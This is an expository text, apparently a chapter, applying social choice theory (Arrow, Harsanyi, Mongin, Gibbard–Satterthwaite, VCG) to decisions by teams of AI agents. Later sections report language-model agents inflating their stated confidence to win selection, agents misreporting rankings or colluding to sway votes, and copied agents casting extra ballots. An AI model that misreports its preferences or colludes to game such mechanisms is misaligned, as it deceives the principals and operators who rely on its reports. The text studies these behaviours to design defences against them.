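A cleverer rule would not help much. Julian Blau and Rajat Deb proved in 1977 that when there are at least as many options as agents, some agent has a veto under any rule that satisfies IIA, avoids cycles, treats options alike and never penalises an option for gaining support. Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, use only Arrow's other conditions and find that, when options outnumber agents, some agent can veto at least a certain number of pairwise decisions. These results matter for teams of AI agents because a small team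 can easily write more plans than it has members.

A veto lets an agent force a tie but not choose the outcome, so its importance depends on what the software does with ties. If the software changes nothing until the group has a strict preference, an agent with a veto can block any change it dislikes. If ties go to an arbiter, the agent can only send the decision to the arbiter.

A company might want its security agent to be able to stop a dangerous release. A veto that applies only to releases is safer than one over every pair of plans, which would also let the agent block the team's choice of database, and could let one faulty agent stop all work. When agents have different principals, vetoes protect each person from changes they oppose, but they also favour whoever is happiest with the current situation.

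### Preferences along a line

Unrestricted domain is unnecessary if some profiles can never occur. Suppose three agents must agree on a spending limit of €100, €200 or €500:

| Agent | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €100 | €200 | €500 |
| 2 | €200 | €500 | €100 |
| 3 | €500 | €200 | €100 |

Each agent has a favourite limit and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting always produces an ordering when the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked along a shared line. The winner is the median voter's favourite, which here is €200. Agents 2 and 3 prefer it to €100, and agents 1 and 2 prefer it to €500.

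One unusual preference can bring the cycle back. Suppose agent 3 wants to buy a dataset that costs €500. It considers any smaller budget a waste, so it now ranks €500 first, €100 second and €200 last. The group then prefers €100 to €200, €200 to €500, and €500 to €100.

With an even number of agents, ties can prevent the group's result from being an ordering. If only agents 1 and 2 vote, they tie on €100 against €200 and on €100 against €500, but both prefer €200 to €500. The economist Hervé Moulin solves this by adding a "phantom" voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking. If the phantom prefers the lowest limit, the group chooses €100. An operator could use the phantom to represent a cautious default.

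Gordienko and colleagues argue that unrestricted domain is unreasonable for benchmarks, because measures of performance behave in systematic ways. They tested 3,486 combinations of models and measures on the 57 subjects of the MMLU benchmark. The rankings were single-peaked on every subject in 40.9% of the combinations. In 46.5%, every subject met at least one of three conditions:

- The rankings are single-peaked.
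- Every set of models divides into two blocks, and each measure ranks one block entirely above the other.
- No two measures disagree about more than one pair of models.

Majority voting produced an ordering in 93.65% of the individual profiles, compared with 66.64% for random rankings.

Much of this agreement came from measures that were almost the same. With three measures of accuracy, 99.98% of profiles were single-peaked. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, only 39.79% were, although majority voting still gave an ordering in 80.84%. Agents that share a model and a goal may resemble the three accuracy measures, while agents with different principals are more likely to conflict as accuracy and efficiency do. On OpenML, another collection of tests, only four of 80 datasets met any of the three conditions, yet majority voting gave an ordering on 40.

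Holliday and Kelley object that restricting the domain is not a practical way to avoid Arrow's theorem, because a democracy cannot throw out an election whenever the ballots fail a mathematical condition. But software can check the votes and switch to another method when the condition fails. Gordienko and colleagues propose using the majority ranking if it is an ordering. If it is not, they look for one option that beats all the others, and failing that, for the smallest group of options that each beat everything outside the group. On OpenML, one model beat all the others on 21 of the 40 datasets without an ordering, and on 18 of the remaining 19 the smallest group excluded at least one model. Because of the fallback, the full procedure can still violate one of Arrow's other conditions, but only when the majority ranking is not an ordering.

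### Restricting preferences by design

A designer can guarantee single-peaked reports by asking each agent for only one number, such as its favourite spending limit. The software can then take the median without producing a cycle.

But this restricts what the agents can report without changing what their principals want. If agent 3 needs €500 for the dataset, the three agents report €100, €200 and €500, and the software chooses €200. That is the worst option for agent 3's principal, and two of the three principals would rather have €100. The principals' preferences still form a cycle, but the form doesn't record it.

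Some restrictions on preferences don't help either. When each person cares only about their own share of a fixed resource, majority voting still cycles, as it did when computing power was divided between simulated universes.

If one company owns all the agents, it can give them the same goal and measure of success so that their rankings mostly agree. This makes voting easier but may defeat the purpose of consulting several agents. For example, a reviewer that looks only for security faults is useful because its ranking may differ from the other agents' rankings.

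Discussion is a gentler way to align preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a 2013 study by List and others that found deliberation sometimes brings people's preferences closer to single-peaked. People may come to agree on what the question is about, such as cost, even if they still disagree about the answer. An AI agent can help by asking its principal whether cost is the main concern. But if Alice's agent changes its ranking because Bob's agent made a persuasive case, it may no longer represent Alice. The agent should report what it learned and let her decide whether to change her mind.

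Ordering options along a single line also works badly for decisions with several parts. Family members may have single-peaked preferences about the price of a trip and about its length, but majority votes between complete plans can still cycle. Voting on price and length separately would avoid this, as long as nobody's preferred length depends on the price.

### When unanimity deserves no deference

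Weak Pareto looks like the hardest condition to reject, and giving it up achieves little by itself. Holliday and Kelley cite a theorem by Yasusuke Murakami and Robert Wilson that replaces weak Pareto with a much weaker condition: for any two options, the group must rank the first strictly above the second in at least one profile. A rule that meets this condition, satisfies IIA and always produces an ordering has either a dictator or, as with judgements, an inverse dictator.

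*Arrow's Impossibility Theorem Without Unanimity* (2009) describes all the rules that satisfy transitivity and IIA, including those that violate unanimity. Some fix part of the ranking in advance. For example, an operator could always rank x and y above z and let a majority decide between x and y. This rule has no dictator and never produces a cycle, but it ranks z last even if every agent ranks it first. If the agents could put any of three or more plans above any other, there would again be a dictator or an inverse dictator over those plans.

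Overruling a unanimous group can still be justified. The agents of competing sellers may all prefer to raise prices together, but the buyers who would pay those prices have no vote. Agents built on the same model may all recommend the same unsafe release because they share a blind spot. Principals may agree on a plan only because they hold conflicting beliefs about what it will do. Sen objects more broadly that weak Pareto makes unanimous preferences decisive regardless of the motives behind them or their implications for rights or equality.

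An operator can handle many of these cases by removing unacceptable plans before the agents vote. The group can then respect unanimity among the remaining plans. But if three or more plans remain, the group still has to decide which of Arrow's other conditions to give up.

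## Using strength of preference

A ranking shows which of two plans an agent prefers but not how strongly, and many critics blame this restriction for Arrow's result. In *Individual and Social Welfare*, Pearce (2021) traces Arrow's use of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) to logical positivism, whose adherents dismissed claims that nobody could test by observation. He thinks positivism also led most economists to misread the theorem as a disturbing paradox.

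The restriction looks especially unnecessary for AI agents. A programmer may have given an agent a reward function, which is a formula that scores outcomes, and anyone with access to the code can read the scores. Suppose we have such scores, or utilities, for the three agents in the cycle:

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Agent 3 | 8 | 4 | 20 |
| Sum | 19 | 15 | 26 |
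| Product | 144 | 120 | 100 |
| Lowest | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The agents' rankings are unchanged, so majority voting still produces a cycle. The rules in the last three rows cannot produce one, because each gives every plan a single number. But each rule produces a different winner. Plan z has the largest sum, x has the largest product, and y has the largest minimum.

### What the numbers have to mean

Economists usually measure an agent's utilities by its choices between lotteries. Agent 1's utility for y is halfway between its utilities for x and z, which means it is indifferent between getting y for certain and tossing a coin for x or z. This would still be true if its utilities were 14, 10 and 6, or 90, 50 and 10. Adding a constant to all of an agent's utilities, or multiplying them by a positive number, makes no difference to what the agent does. But it can change what the group does:

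| Rule | Original utilities | Agent 3's divided by 4 | 5 added to agent 1's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | z | x | z |
| Largest product | x | x | z |
| Highest minimum | y | x | z |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen showed in 1970 that cardinal utilities do not avoid Arrow's impossibility unless we can also compare them between agents. Under IIA, the group can use only the agents' utilities for x and y when it compares those two plans. If an agent prefers x to y, we can rescale its utilities so that x gets 1 and y gets 0 without changing what they mean. Once we do this for every agent, the utilities show only which plan each agent prefers, so Arrow's theorem applies. An agent's utilities can show how strongly it prefers x to y only by comparison with a third plan, which IIA excludes.

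Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved a related result for rules that must produce a group utility function instead of a ranking. The impossibility carries over, but only if the rule must also be continuous, meaning that tiny changes in the agents' utilities never make the group's utilities jump.

Each of the three rules in the table needs a different comparison between agents:

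- *The sum* needs comparable differences. We must be able to say that agent 3 gains more from a move from x to z than agent 1 loses, but we need not know which of them is better off.
- *The minimum* needs comparable levels. We must be able to say that agent 1 is worse off under z than agent 2 is under x, but we need not know by how much.
- *The product* needs no common unit, but each agent's zero must mean something, such as getting nothing at all.

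If the agents' utilities can be compared in the way a rule requires, the rule can meet all of Arrow's conditions, with IIA restated for utilities. The choice between rules is then a moral one. Classical utilitarians add utilities, while the philosopher John Rawls gave priority to the worst off.

This choice affects what it means for an AI system to be aligned. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (Berdoz and Wattenhofer, 2024) calls an AI policymaker aligned if it always maximises expected social welfare, with future welfare counting for less than present welfare. Under conditions that include weak Pareto, IIA and anonymity, the paper measures social welfare with a family of formulas that includes the average, the minimum and a form of the product. The suitable formula depends mostly on how far people's utilities can be measured and compared, so the same policy could count as aligned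 under one assumption about comparability and misaligned under another. The paper also requires everyone to report utilities between fixed limits, but notes that this does not make the reports comparable.

With grades, a group can compare levels without measuring differences. Each agent could grade each plan excellent, good, acceptable or poor, and the group could rank the plans by their median grades. With an odd number of agents, this rule meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed the idea in 2007, and Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem does not cover this kind of voting. But the agents must mean the same thing by each grade. If one agent's "good" could be another's "acceptable", the grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and a result closely related to Arrow's applies.

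### The units of a reward function

Reading an agent's code reveals its reward function, but the programmer may have chosen the units arbitrarily. For example, a company might have one agent that counts euros saved and another that counts minutes saved.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 (euros) | 300 | 100 | 205 |
| Agent 2 (minutes) | 10 | 40 | 25 |

The company could combine these rewards in several ways:

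| Method | x | y | z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add euros and minutes | 310 | 140 | 230 | x |
| Add euros and seconds | 900 | 2,500 | 1,705 | y |
| Rescale each agent's worst plan to 0 and best to 1, then add | 1 | 1 | 1.025 | z |
| Divide by each agent's best score, then add | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.31 | y |

Changing minutes to seconds changes the winner from x to y, although agent 2 would act the same way under either reward function.

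The last two methods are normalisations, which remove the effect of units by putting the agents' scores on a common scale. Each assumes that the scores have something in common. Rescaling from 0 to 1 assumes that the difference between the best and worst plans matters equally to every agent. An agent that hardly cares which plan wins then has as much influence as one that could lose all its data. Dividing by the best score assumes that zero means the same for every agent. A third method gives each agent's scores the same variance, so an agent's influence depends on which plans are on the list.

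Because the company owns both agents, it can set an exchange rate. Plan x is best if a minute is worth less than about €6.33, y if it is worth more than €7, and z in between. If the agents had different principals, nobody might have the right to set the rate.

Normalisation can also break IIA. In the three-agent example, rescaling each agent's utilities from 0 to 1 gives totals of 1.25 for x, 1.5 for y and 1.75 for z, so z wins. If x becomes unavailable, the utilities are rescaled over y and z alone. Agents 1 and 2 now give 1 to y and 0 to z, while agent 3 does the reverse, so y wins by 2 to 1. With only two plans left, rescaling gives every preference the same weight, however strong it is.

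Language models' preferences are not written down as a formula, so researchers have to estimate a model's utilities from its choices. Earlier experiments showed that these choices may depend on the order of the options. Even a perfect estimate would not provide a common unit for comparing utilities across models.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, a group must add its members' utilities. Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, gives a general version of the result:

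Suppose every agent and the group maximise expected utility using the same probabilities. If the group is indifferent between two options whenever every agent is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, plus a constant.

So far the weights could be negative. If the group must also rank one option at least as high as another whenever every agent does, the weights can all be chosen to be zero or positive. They can all be chosen to be positive if the group must also strictly prefer one option to another whenever at least one agent strictly prefers it and no agent ranks it lower.

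The proof first shows that the group's utility depends only on the agents' utilities, because the group must be indifferent between two options that give every agent the same expected utility. Each agent's utility for a lottery between two options is the probability-weighted average of its utilities for those options, and the same must hold for the group. The group's utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, plus a constant.

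An example shows why the group cannot give extra priority to the worst off. Suppose Alice and Bob have these utilities:

| Option | Alice | Bob | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss between A and B | 5 expected | 5 expected | 0 after the toss |

If the group maximises the lowest utility anyone has once the outcome is known, it chooses C, even though both Alice and Bob prefer the coin toss. If it instead maximises the lowest expected utility before the toss, it prefers the toss to both A and B. The group then isn't maximising expected utility, because an expected-utility maximiser never prefers a lottery to the best prize in it.

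The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* uses this result to argue that an AI serving humanity must add people's utilities. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.) According to the post, an AI that cared about equality for its own sake might do something that everyone opposed.

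A reader of the post challenged the premise that the group must maximise expected utility. Suppose one agent wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into staples, and each has a 30% chance of winning if they fight. Both would prefer a coin toss, which gives each a 50% chance. A merged agent that maximises expected utility can be indifferent between tossing the coin and making paperclips, but it can't prefer the toss for its fairness. The two agents could toss the coin first and then build an AI that serves the winner, but the fairness would come from their agreement, not from the AI's preferences.

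Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't determine the weights. The version above allows a weight of 1 for Alice and 0 for Bob, or any other division. The weights have no meaning until we fix the units, since doubling Alice's utilities and halving her weight leaves the group's preferences the same. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, Harsanyi (1955) thought that whether the weights had an objective basis depended on how much factual information about people was available. For AI agents, that information would have to show how much a unit of reward is worth to the principal, which the reward function alone cannot show.

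### Arrow or Harsanyi?

In 2013, users of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, debated which theorem applies to an AI that combines people's values. *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* argued that Arrow's theorem was among the strongest objections to Yudkowsky's CEV proposal. It added that using cardinal preferences would not help, because Kalai and Schmeidler had extended the impossibility to them using a continuity axiom, and standard expected utility theory also has a continuity axiom.

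The mistake in this argument is to treat two kinds of continuity as one. In the standard theory, continuity concerns how one agent ranks lotteries, while in Kalai and Schmeidler's theorem it concerns how the group's preferences respond to changes in the agents' preferences. Agents can satisfy the first condition even if the aggregation rule violates the second.

In the most popular reply, Qiaochu Yuan suggested that Harsanyi's theorem was more relevant than Arrow's. Yudkowsky then asked what was supposed to go wrong if we added everyone's utilities and ignored their scales. Nisan answered that Kalai and Schmeidler treat two utility functions as the same if they differ only in scale and starting point, so the rule has to set a scale for each person. Normalising the utilities does this, but the scales can change when some outcomes become unavailable. Yuan added that if the numbers have a meaning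 of their own, Kalai and Schmeidler's theorem doesn't apply to adding them.

If aggregation ignores scale, a "utility monster", a being whose utilities are far larger than everyone else's, could get everything. Yudkowsky was unwilling to trade a star's worth of paperclips for one small happy being, even if the trade left him better off overall. To avoid utility monsters, he imagined an auction in which every agent has the same amount to spend. This replaces equal utility scales with equal budgets, which also need a justification.

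Harsanyi's theorem is consistent with Arrow's and with Kalai and Schmeidler's because it concerns one profile at a time. It allows the group to choose new weights whenever the agents' preferences or the available options change, as normalisation does. The other two theorems also restrict how the group's preferences may differ from one profile to another. A designer who accepts Harsanyi's conditions knows that the AI should maximise a weighted sum, but still has to choose the weights. If the weights depend only on the agents' preferences, the problem with IIA returns.

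### When the agents' beliefs differ

Harsanyi's theorem requires everyone to use the same probabilities, but agents that have read different documents may disagree about the facts as well as what they want. Suppose two agents can bet some of their principals' computing time on whether s1 or s2 is true. Agent 1 wins if s1 is true, and agent 2 wins if s2 is true. Each values winning at +1, losing at −2, and not betting at 0.

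| | Probability of s1 | Value in s1 | Value in s2 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.9 | +1 | −2 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = +0.7 |
| Agent 2 | 0.1 | −2 | +1 | 0.1 × (−2) + 0.9 × 1 = +0.7 |
| Average | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Both agents want to bet, but a group with their average beliefs and values would refuse, and would do so at any probabilities, because the bet's average value is negative in both states.

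Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) showed that this conflict is general in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on the agents' beliefs and its values only on their values. They also required that the method of combining beliefs preserve unanimous beliefs, and that the whole procedure always produce Pareto optimal decisions, meaning that no alternative would be better for one agent without being worse for another. Only dictatorial methods of combining beliefs meet these conditions.

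Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, reached a similar conclusion for a single profile, without comparing what the group would do if the agents changed their minds. His later paper states the result for two agents under these conditions:

- Both agents and the group maximise expected utility, and none of them values an outcome differently depending on the state in which it occurs.
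- The agents have different probabilities.
- Neither agent's utility function is a rescaled copy of the other's, or of its reverse.

The group then satisfies weak Pareto only if it has the same probabilities and preferences over outcomes as one of the agents. If the group must also favour an option that one agent strictly prefers when the other is indifferent, no group preference meets both requirements. A group that copied agent 1, for example, would ignore agent 2's preference whenever agent 1 was indifferent.

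Unequal weights do not solve the problem. Suppose the group gives s1 a probability of 0.9, as agent 1 does, and gives agent 1's values a weight of 80%. It now accepts the bet. But suppose the bet changes so that, if s1 is true, there is only a 30% chance that agent 1 is paid and a 70% chance that nothing happens. The terms for s2 stay the same. Agent 1 expects +0.07 from this new bet and agent 2 expects +0.84, yet the group values it at −0.03 and refuses.

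With more than two agents, Mongin's result needs stronger assumptions. If no agent's probabilities are a weighted combination of the others', weak Pareto forces the group to adopt one agent's utilities. If no agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant, weak Pareto forces the group to adopt one agent's probabilities. When both assumptions hold, the group's utilities and probabilities come from the same agent. Mongin explains that the assumption about utilities holds exactly when, for each agent, there are two lotteries that only that agent is not indifferent between.

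There are several exceptions. If the agents have the same beliefs, the group can use Harsanyi's weighted sum. If they have the same values, it can average their beliefs. In groups of three or more, other compromises may be possible when some agents' beliefs or values are combinations of the others'.

The group could also let its values depend on the state and add the agents' expected utilities. In the example, this gives the bet a value of +1.4, so the group accepts it. This method always satisfies Pareto, but one can no longer infer the group's beliefs from its choices, because many combinations of probabilities and values would lead to the same choices. Mongin considers this too great a loss for a theory of rational belief.

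Allowing agents to depart from expected utility does not help either. In *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, Zuber (2015) studied a much wider class of preferences and found that consistent aggregation was impossible unless everyone maximised expected utility and held the same beliefs.

### Agreement for conflicting reasons

One response is to reject the requirement that the group respect every unanimous preference. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. Each wants to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is more than five in six, and they cannot both be right. Their agreement, like the bet on computing time, is an example of what Mongin called spurious unanimity, where disagreements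 about facts and values cancel out.

Gilboa and colleagues restrict Pareto to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. If all the agents are indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. Under some technical assumptions about the probabilities, they prove that this condition holds exactly when the group's utilities are a weighted sum of the agents' utilities and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs. (The weights for probabilities add up to 1, and the two sets of weights can differ.)

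A condition about shared beliefs also determines how the group should combine conflicting ones. The proof starts from events that every agent considers 50% likely. Every agent is indifferent between betting on such an event and betting against it for the same prizes, so the group must be indifferent too, which means it must also give the event a probability of 50%. Gilboa and colleagues extend this link between the agents' probabilities and the group's to events on which the agents disagree. A group that averages the agents' beliefs and values satisfies the condition and can refuse the bet on computing time.

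Gilboa and colleagues warn that a ruling party might use the impossibility theorems as an excuse to ignore minorities. They argue that the theorems cannot justify this because the theorems depend on an implausible version of Pareto. However, their own condition allows one agent to have all the weight, so ruling out a dictator requires a further condition.

Mongin also prefers to apply the Pareto principle only to values. People may be entitled to the last word on what they want, but evidence can show that they are wrong about the facts, even when they all agree. His reservation is that judgements about outcomes depend on facts too. For example, people consider a hole in the ozone layer bad because of what science has found about its effects. The method also requires more information. An orchestrator that knows only which options the agents prefer cannot separate their beliefs from their values,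 so it would have to ask each agent for both probabilities and utilities.

In the debate about Harsanyi's theorem and CEV, one participant suggested replacing everyone's probabilities with those of a better-informed AI. The AI would respect what people would want if they knew the probabilities as well as it did. This restores shared beliefs, which makes a weighted sum possible again. But it also lets the AI decide every factual question, which is reasonable only if its forecasts deserve that much trust.

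### Weights that shift as predictions come true

Restricting the Pareto requirement may make people unwilling to share an AI system. If Alice and Bob both expect to gain from a bet that their shared system would refuse, they may prefer separate systems. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) therefore keeps the full Pareto requirement and examines how a machine should act for two principals with different beliefs.

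In Critch's example, a robot will find a cake and can give it all to Alice, give it all to Bob or cut it in half. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice thinks the cake has a 90% chance of looking red to the robot and a 10% chance of looking green. Bob believes the reverse. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. But if the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

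A robot that evaluates its options after seeing the cake, using fixed weights, cannot match this. With equal weights, for instance, it always cuts the cake in half. Critch proves that a policy is Pareto optimal only if, for some starting weights, the machine makes each decision by maximising

w₁ × P₁ × E₁ + w₂ × P₂ × E₂.

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, and E₁ and E₂ are the utilities that Alice and Bob would each expect, given their own beliefs and what the robot has seen. P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities they each assigned in advance to what the robot has seen, given its actions. If both starting weights are 0.5 and the cake looks red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, nine times Bob's weight of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving her the whole cake then scores 13.5, cutting it in half scores 10, and giving it all to Bob scores 1.5. If Alice and Bob had the same beliefs, P₁ would always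 equal P₂, the ratio of their weights would stay the same, and the formula would reduce to Harsanyi's.

Critch's machine avoids Mongin's impossibility because it has no single set of beliefs separate from its values. It judges Alice's interests by her beliefs and Bob's by his. It acts as if either Alice or Bob is right about both the facts and the proper goal, and it looks for evidence about which one is.

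The drawback is that someone who makes bad predictions loses influence over every later decision. After three independent observations, each of which Alice had given a 90% chance and Bob a 10% chance, her weight is 729 times his. Being wrong doesn't make Bob's needs less important, but he accepted this risk when he expected to win. The arrangement is fair only if both principals understood the terms at the start and could bear the loss.

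Critch also assumes that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and that neither wants to change their mind in response. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice has not, she might prefer to learn from it instead of betting against him. Alice and Bob still have to set the starting weights by bargaining, and neither will agree to a policy that leaves them worse off than having their own machine. They may also have reasons to exaggerate their utilities.

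Shifting weights makes most sense for principals who want to take opposite sides of a bet. If one company owns both agents, it gains nothing when one agent gains at the other's expense. The company should use the more accurate agent's forecasts, but it has no reason to give that agent's goals more weight.

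## Misreporting and copied agents

An agent may get a result it prefers by misreporting its preferences. In the five-agent Borda example, if two agents prefer y to x and x to z, they can make y win instead of x by both ranking x last. An owner can also run many copies of one AI agent and collect a ballot for each, a problem that human committees rarely face.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

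The philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Robin Farquharson conjectured in 1961 that almost every voting rule rewards some false ballots. Allan Gibbard proved it in 1973, and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved it independently in 1975:

Suppose a rule always chooses exactly one winner, at least three options can win, and the agents may submit any rankings. If no agent can gain by misreporting its ranking, the rule has a dictator, an agent whose favourite among the possible winners always wins.

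With only two possible winners, majority voting is strategy-proof, because voting for the option you like less can never help you. With three or more, letting the rule declare ties does little to prevent misreporting. John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz proved that if such a rule treats agents alike and lets every option win, some agent who is either optimistic or pessimistic about how ties will be broken can sometimes gain by casting a false ballot. The only possible exceptions are rules whose tied winners always include every agent's favourite.

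The proof turns a strategy-proof rule into a collective ranking and then applies Arrow's theorem. For simplicity, we assume that every option can win and that no agent's ranking contains ties.

If x wins and one agent then changes its report without moving x below any option it had ranked lower, x must still win. Suppose y won instead. If the agent's old ranking put y above x, an agent with that ranking would gain by submitting the new one. If the old ranking put x above y, so does the new one, and an agent with the new ranking would gain by submitting the old one.

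So x wins whenever every agent ranks it first, since x wins in some profile and moving it up cannot make it lose. Similarly, if every agent puts x and y in the top two places, one of them wins.

We can compare x and y collectively by moving both to the top of every agent's ranking, keeping their order, and seeing which wins. Rearranging the other options cannot change the winner, so the comparison depends only on how the agents rank x and y, as independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires. The comparisons also satisfy weak Pareto, and they never form a cycle, because if x, y and z all move to the top, the one that wins also beats each of the other two. By Arrow's theorem, some agent is a dictator over the collective ranking. That agent's favourite must always win, because any other winner would also beat the favourite in the collective comparison, which contradicts the dictatorship.

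### Scores and lotteries

Gibbard's proof also covers ballots that are not rankings. If a procedure has at least three possible outcomes and involves neither chance nor a dictator, some agent will have no ballot that is best however the others vote.

Suppose agents score each plan from 0 to 10 and the highest total wins. An agent likes x best, y second and z least. It should give y a 0 if only x and y have a realistic chance of winning, but a 10 if only y and z do. Comparable scores can avoid Arrow's theorem, but they still give agents reasons to exaggerate.

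In 1977 Gibbard extended the result to rules that use chance. *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs* (2015) explains that every strategy-proof rule of this kind is a lottery over simpler rules. In each simpler rule, either only one agent's ballot matters or only two options can win. A strategy-proof rule that is also Pareto efficient must be a lottery over dictators.

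Only one such lottery treats all agents equally. It picks an agent at random, with equal chances, and adopts that agent's favourite option. An agent has no reason to lie, because its ballot matters only if it is picked, and then the option it named is chosen.

But this rule ignores compromises. Suppose three family members each have a favourite trip that they value at 10 and the others value at 0, while all three value a fourth trip at 8. Picking one member at random and taking their favourite trip gives each person 3.3 on average and never selects the fourth trip. The rule can also produce incoherent plans if it draws a new agent for each decision. And if one agent among 100 is faulty, the rule selects that agent's favourite option 1% of the time, however dangerous it is.

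If rankings can contain ties, the selected agent may have two favourites, and something else must decide between them. Brandl (2015) proved in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* that no extension of random dictatorship to such rankings is both efficient and strategy-proof.

### Payments

Another way to discourage lies is to charge agents for their influence. Suppose the utilities from the earlier three-agent example are amounts in euros:

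| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Agent 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Agent 3 | 8 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 19 | 15 | 26 |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) scheme, the group chooses the plan with the largest reported total, and each agent pays for the loss its participation causes the others. Plan z wins. Without agent 3, the other two could have had a plan worth €11 to them, but z gives them only €6, so agent 3 pays €5. The others pay nothing, because z would still win if either one were absent.

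If agent 1 claims that x is worth €17, plan x wins with a total of €27. Agent 1 gains €8 from the change but pays €15, because the other agents' total falls from €25 to €10. In general, each agent ends up with its own value for the chosen plan plus the others' reported values, minus an amount it cannot affect. It therefore wants the plan with the largest true total, and an honest report helps the rule find that plan.

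The scheme assumes that money measures what matters to each principal, which favours rich principals. The payments must also leave the group, since refunds that depend on the reports could give agents a reason to lie again. Agents can also cheat together. If agents 1 and 2, who both prefer y to z, each claim that y is worth €30, y wins with €64. Neither pays anything, because y would still have won if either had been absent.

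In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a related scheme on groups of six language-model agents. Each agent stated its confidence that its contribution was relevant to a query, and a coordinator selected the two most confident. When selection brought a benefit, the agents raised their stated confidence by an average of 0.218 on a 0-to-1 scale, and 95.8% of eligible agents crossed the cutoff for selection. Adding a reward for accurate confidence reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff. Under that reward, the penalty for a lie is proportional to the square of its size, so a small exaggeration is barely penalized but can bring the full benefit of selection.

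The full scheme cancels the benefit of selection, rewards accuracy using random audits, and adds a VCG charge. The agents used a tool that showed them the expected payoff of each possible report. Their reports differed from their original beliefs by an average of 0.014, compared with 0.325 under the accuracy reward alone, and the share crossing the cutoff was 0.8% instead of 75.3%. A version without the VCG charge did about as well, at 0.007 and 2.1%, so most of the improvement came from cancelling the benefit. In simulations, the charge helped more when agents calculated their payoffs imprecisely.

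The scheme works only if the operator knows what selection is worth to the agents. When the operator's estimate was off by 5%, simulated agents' reports led to the right selection only 46.5% of the time. Zhou and colleagues do not address collusion or benefits that agents receive from outside the system, which they leave to future work.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) makes the more basic objection that VCG assumes each agent has one fixed set of values, while a language model's preferences can depend on its prompt. It proves that, under any payment scheme, some assignment of prompts gives at least one agent a reason to misreport. The objection is weaker if the principals state the values and make the payments themselves, because rewording an agent's prompt does not change what its principal wants.

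### Medians and separate votes

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem assumes that agents may have any ranking, so it need not hold for a group whose preferences are single-peaked. In the earlier example, where three agents want spending limits of €100, €200 and €500, the median is €200. If the third agent asks for €10,000 instead of €500, the median stays the same. It could change the median only by asking for less than €200, which would move the limit further from the €500 it wants.

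This protection disappears if preferences are not single-peaked. If the third agent needs €500 for a dataset and likes €200 least, it can lower the median to €100 by reporting €100.

Stanford's chapter describes a similar escape for groups deciding several yes-or-no questions. If an agent's opinion of each item never depends on which other items the group adopts, the group can vote on each item separately without giving anyone a reason to lie. However, the combined result may be bad for everyone. For example, suppose three agents each want a different feature, valuing it at 3 and each of the other two at −1. Majority votes reject all three features, although every agent would gain 1 if the group adopted them all.

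### The difficulty of finding a useful lie

An agent that could gain by lying may not be able to work out how. John Bartholdi and James Orlin showed that, under the single transferable vote, finding a useful false ballot is computationally hard in general. Such results concern the hardest cases in elections with many options, so finding one may still be easy in a typical case.

The difficulty of computing a useful misreport gives small teams of AI agents almost no protection. Five plans have only 120 possible rankings, and the program used in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* tries them all. Ten plans have about 3.6 million, which an agent that can write and run code can still check quickly.

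Hiding the other agents' ballots is a better defence. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate under Limited Information*, trained more than 100,000 neural networks to vote strategically in elections with three to six candidates, giving them varying amounts of information about the other votes. The networks learned to manipulate the Borda count fairly easily but were less successful with instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes. Secrecy may protect less when the agents are copies of one model, since each could predict the others' ballots by computing how it would vote in their place.

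### Reading an agent's goals

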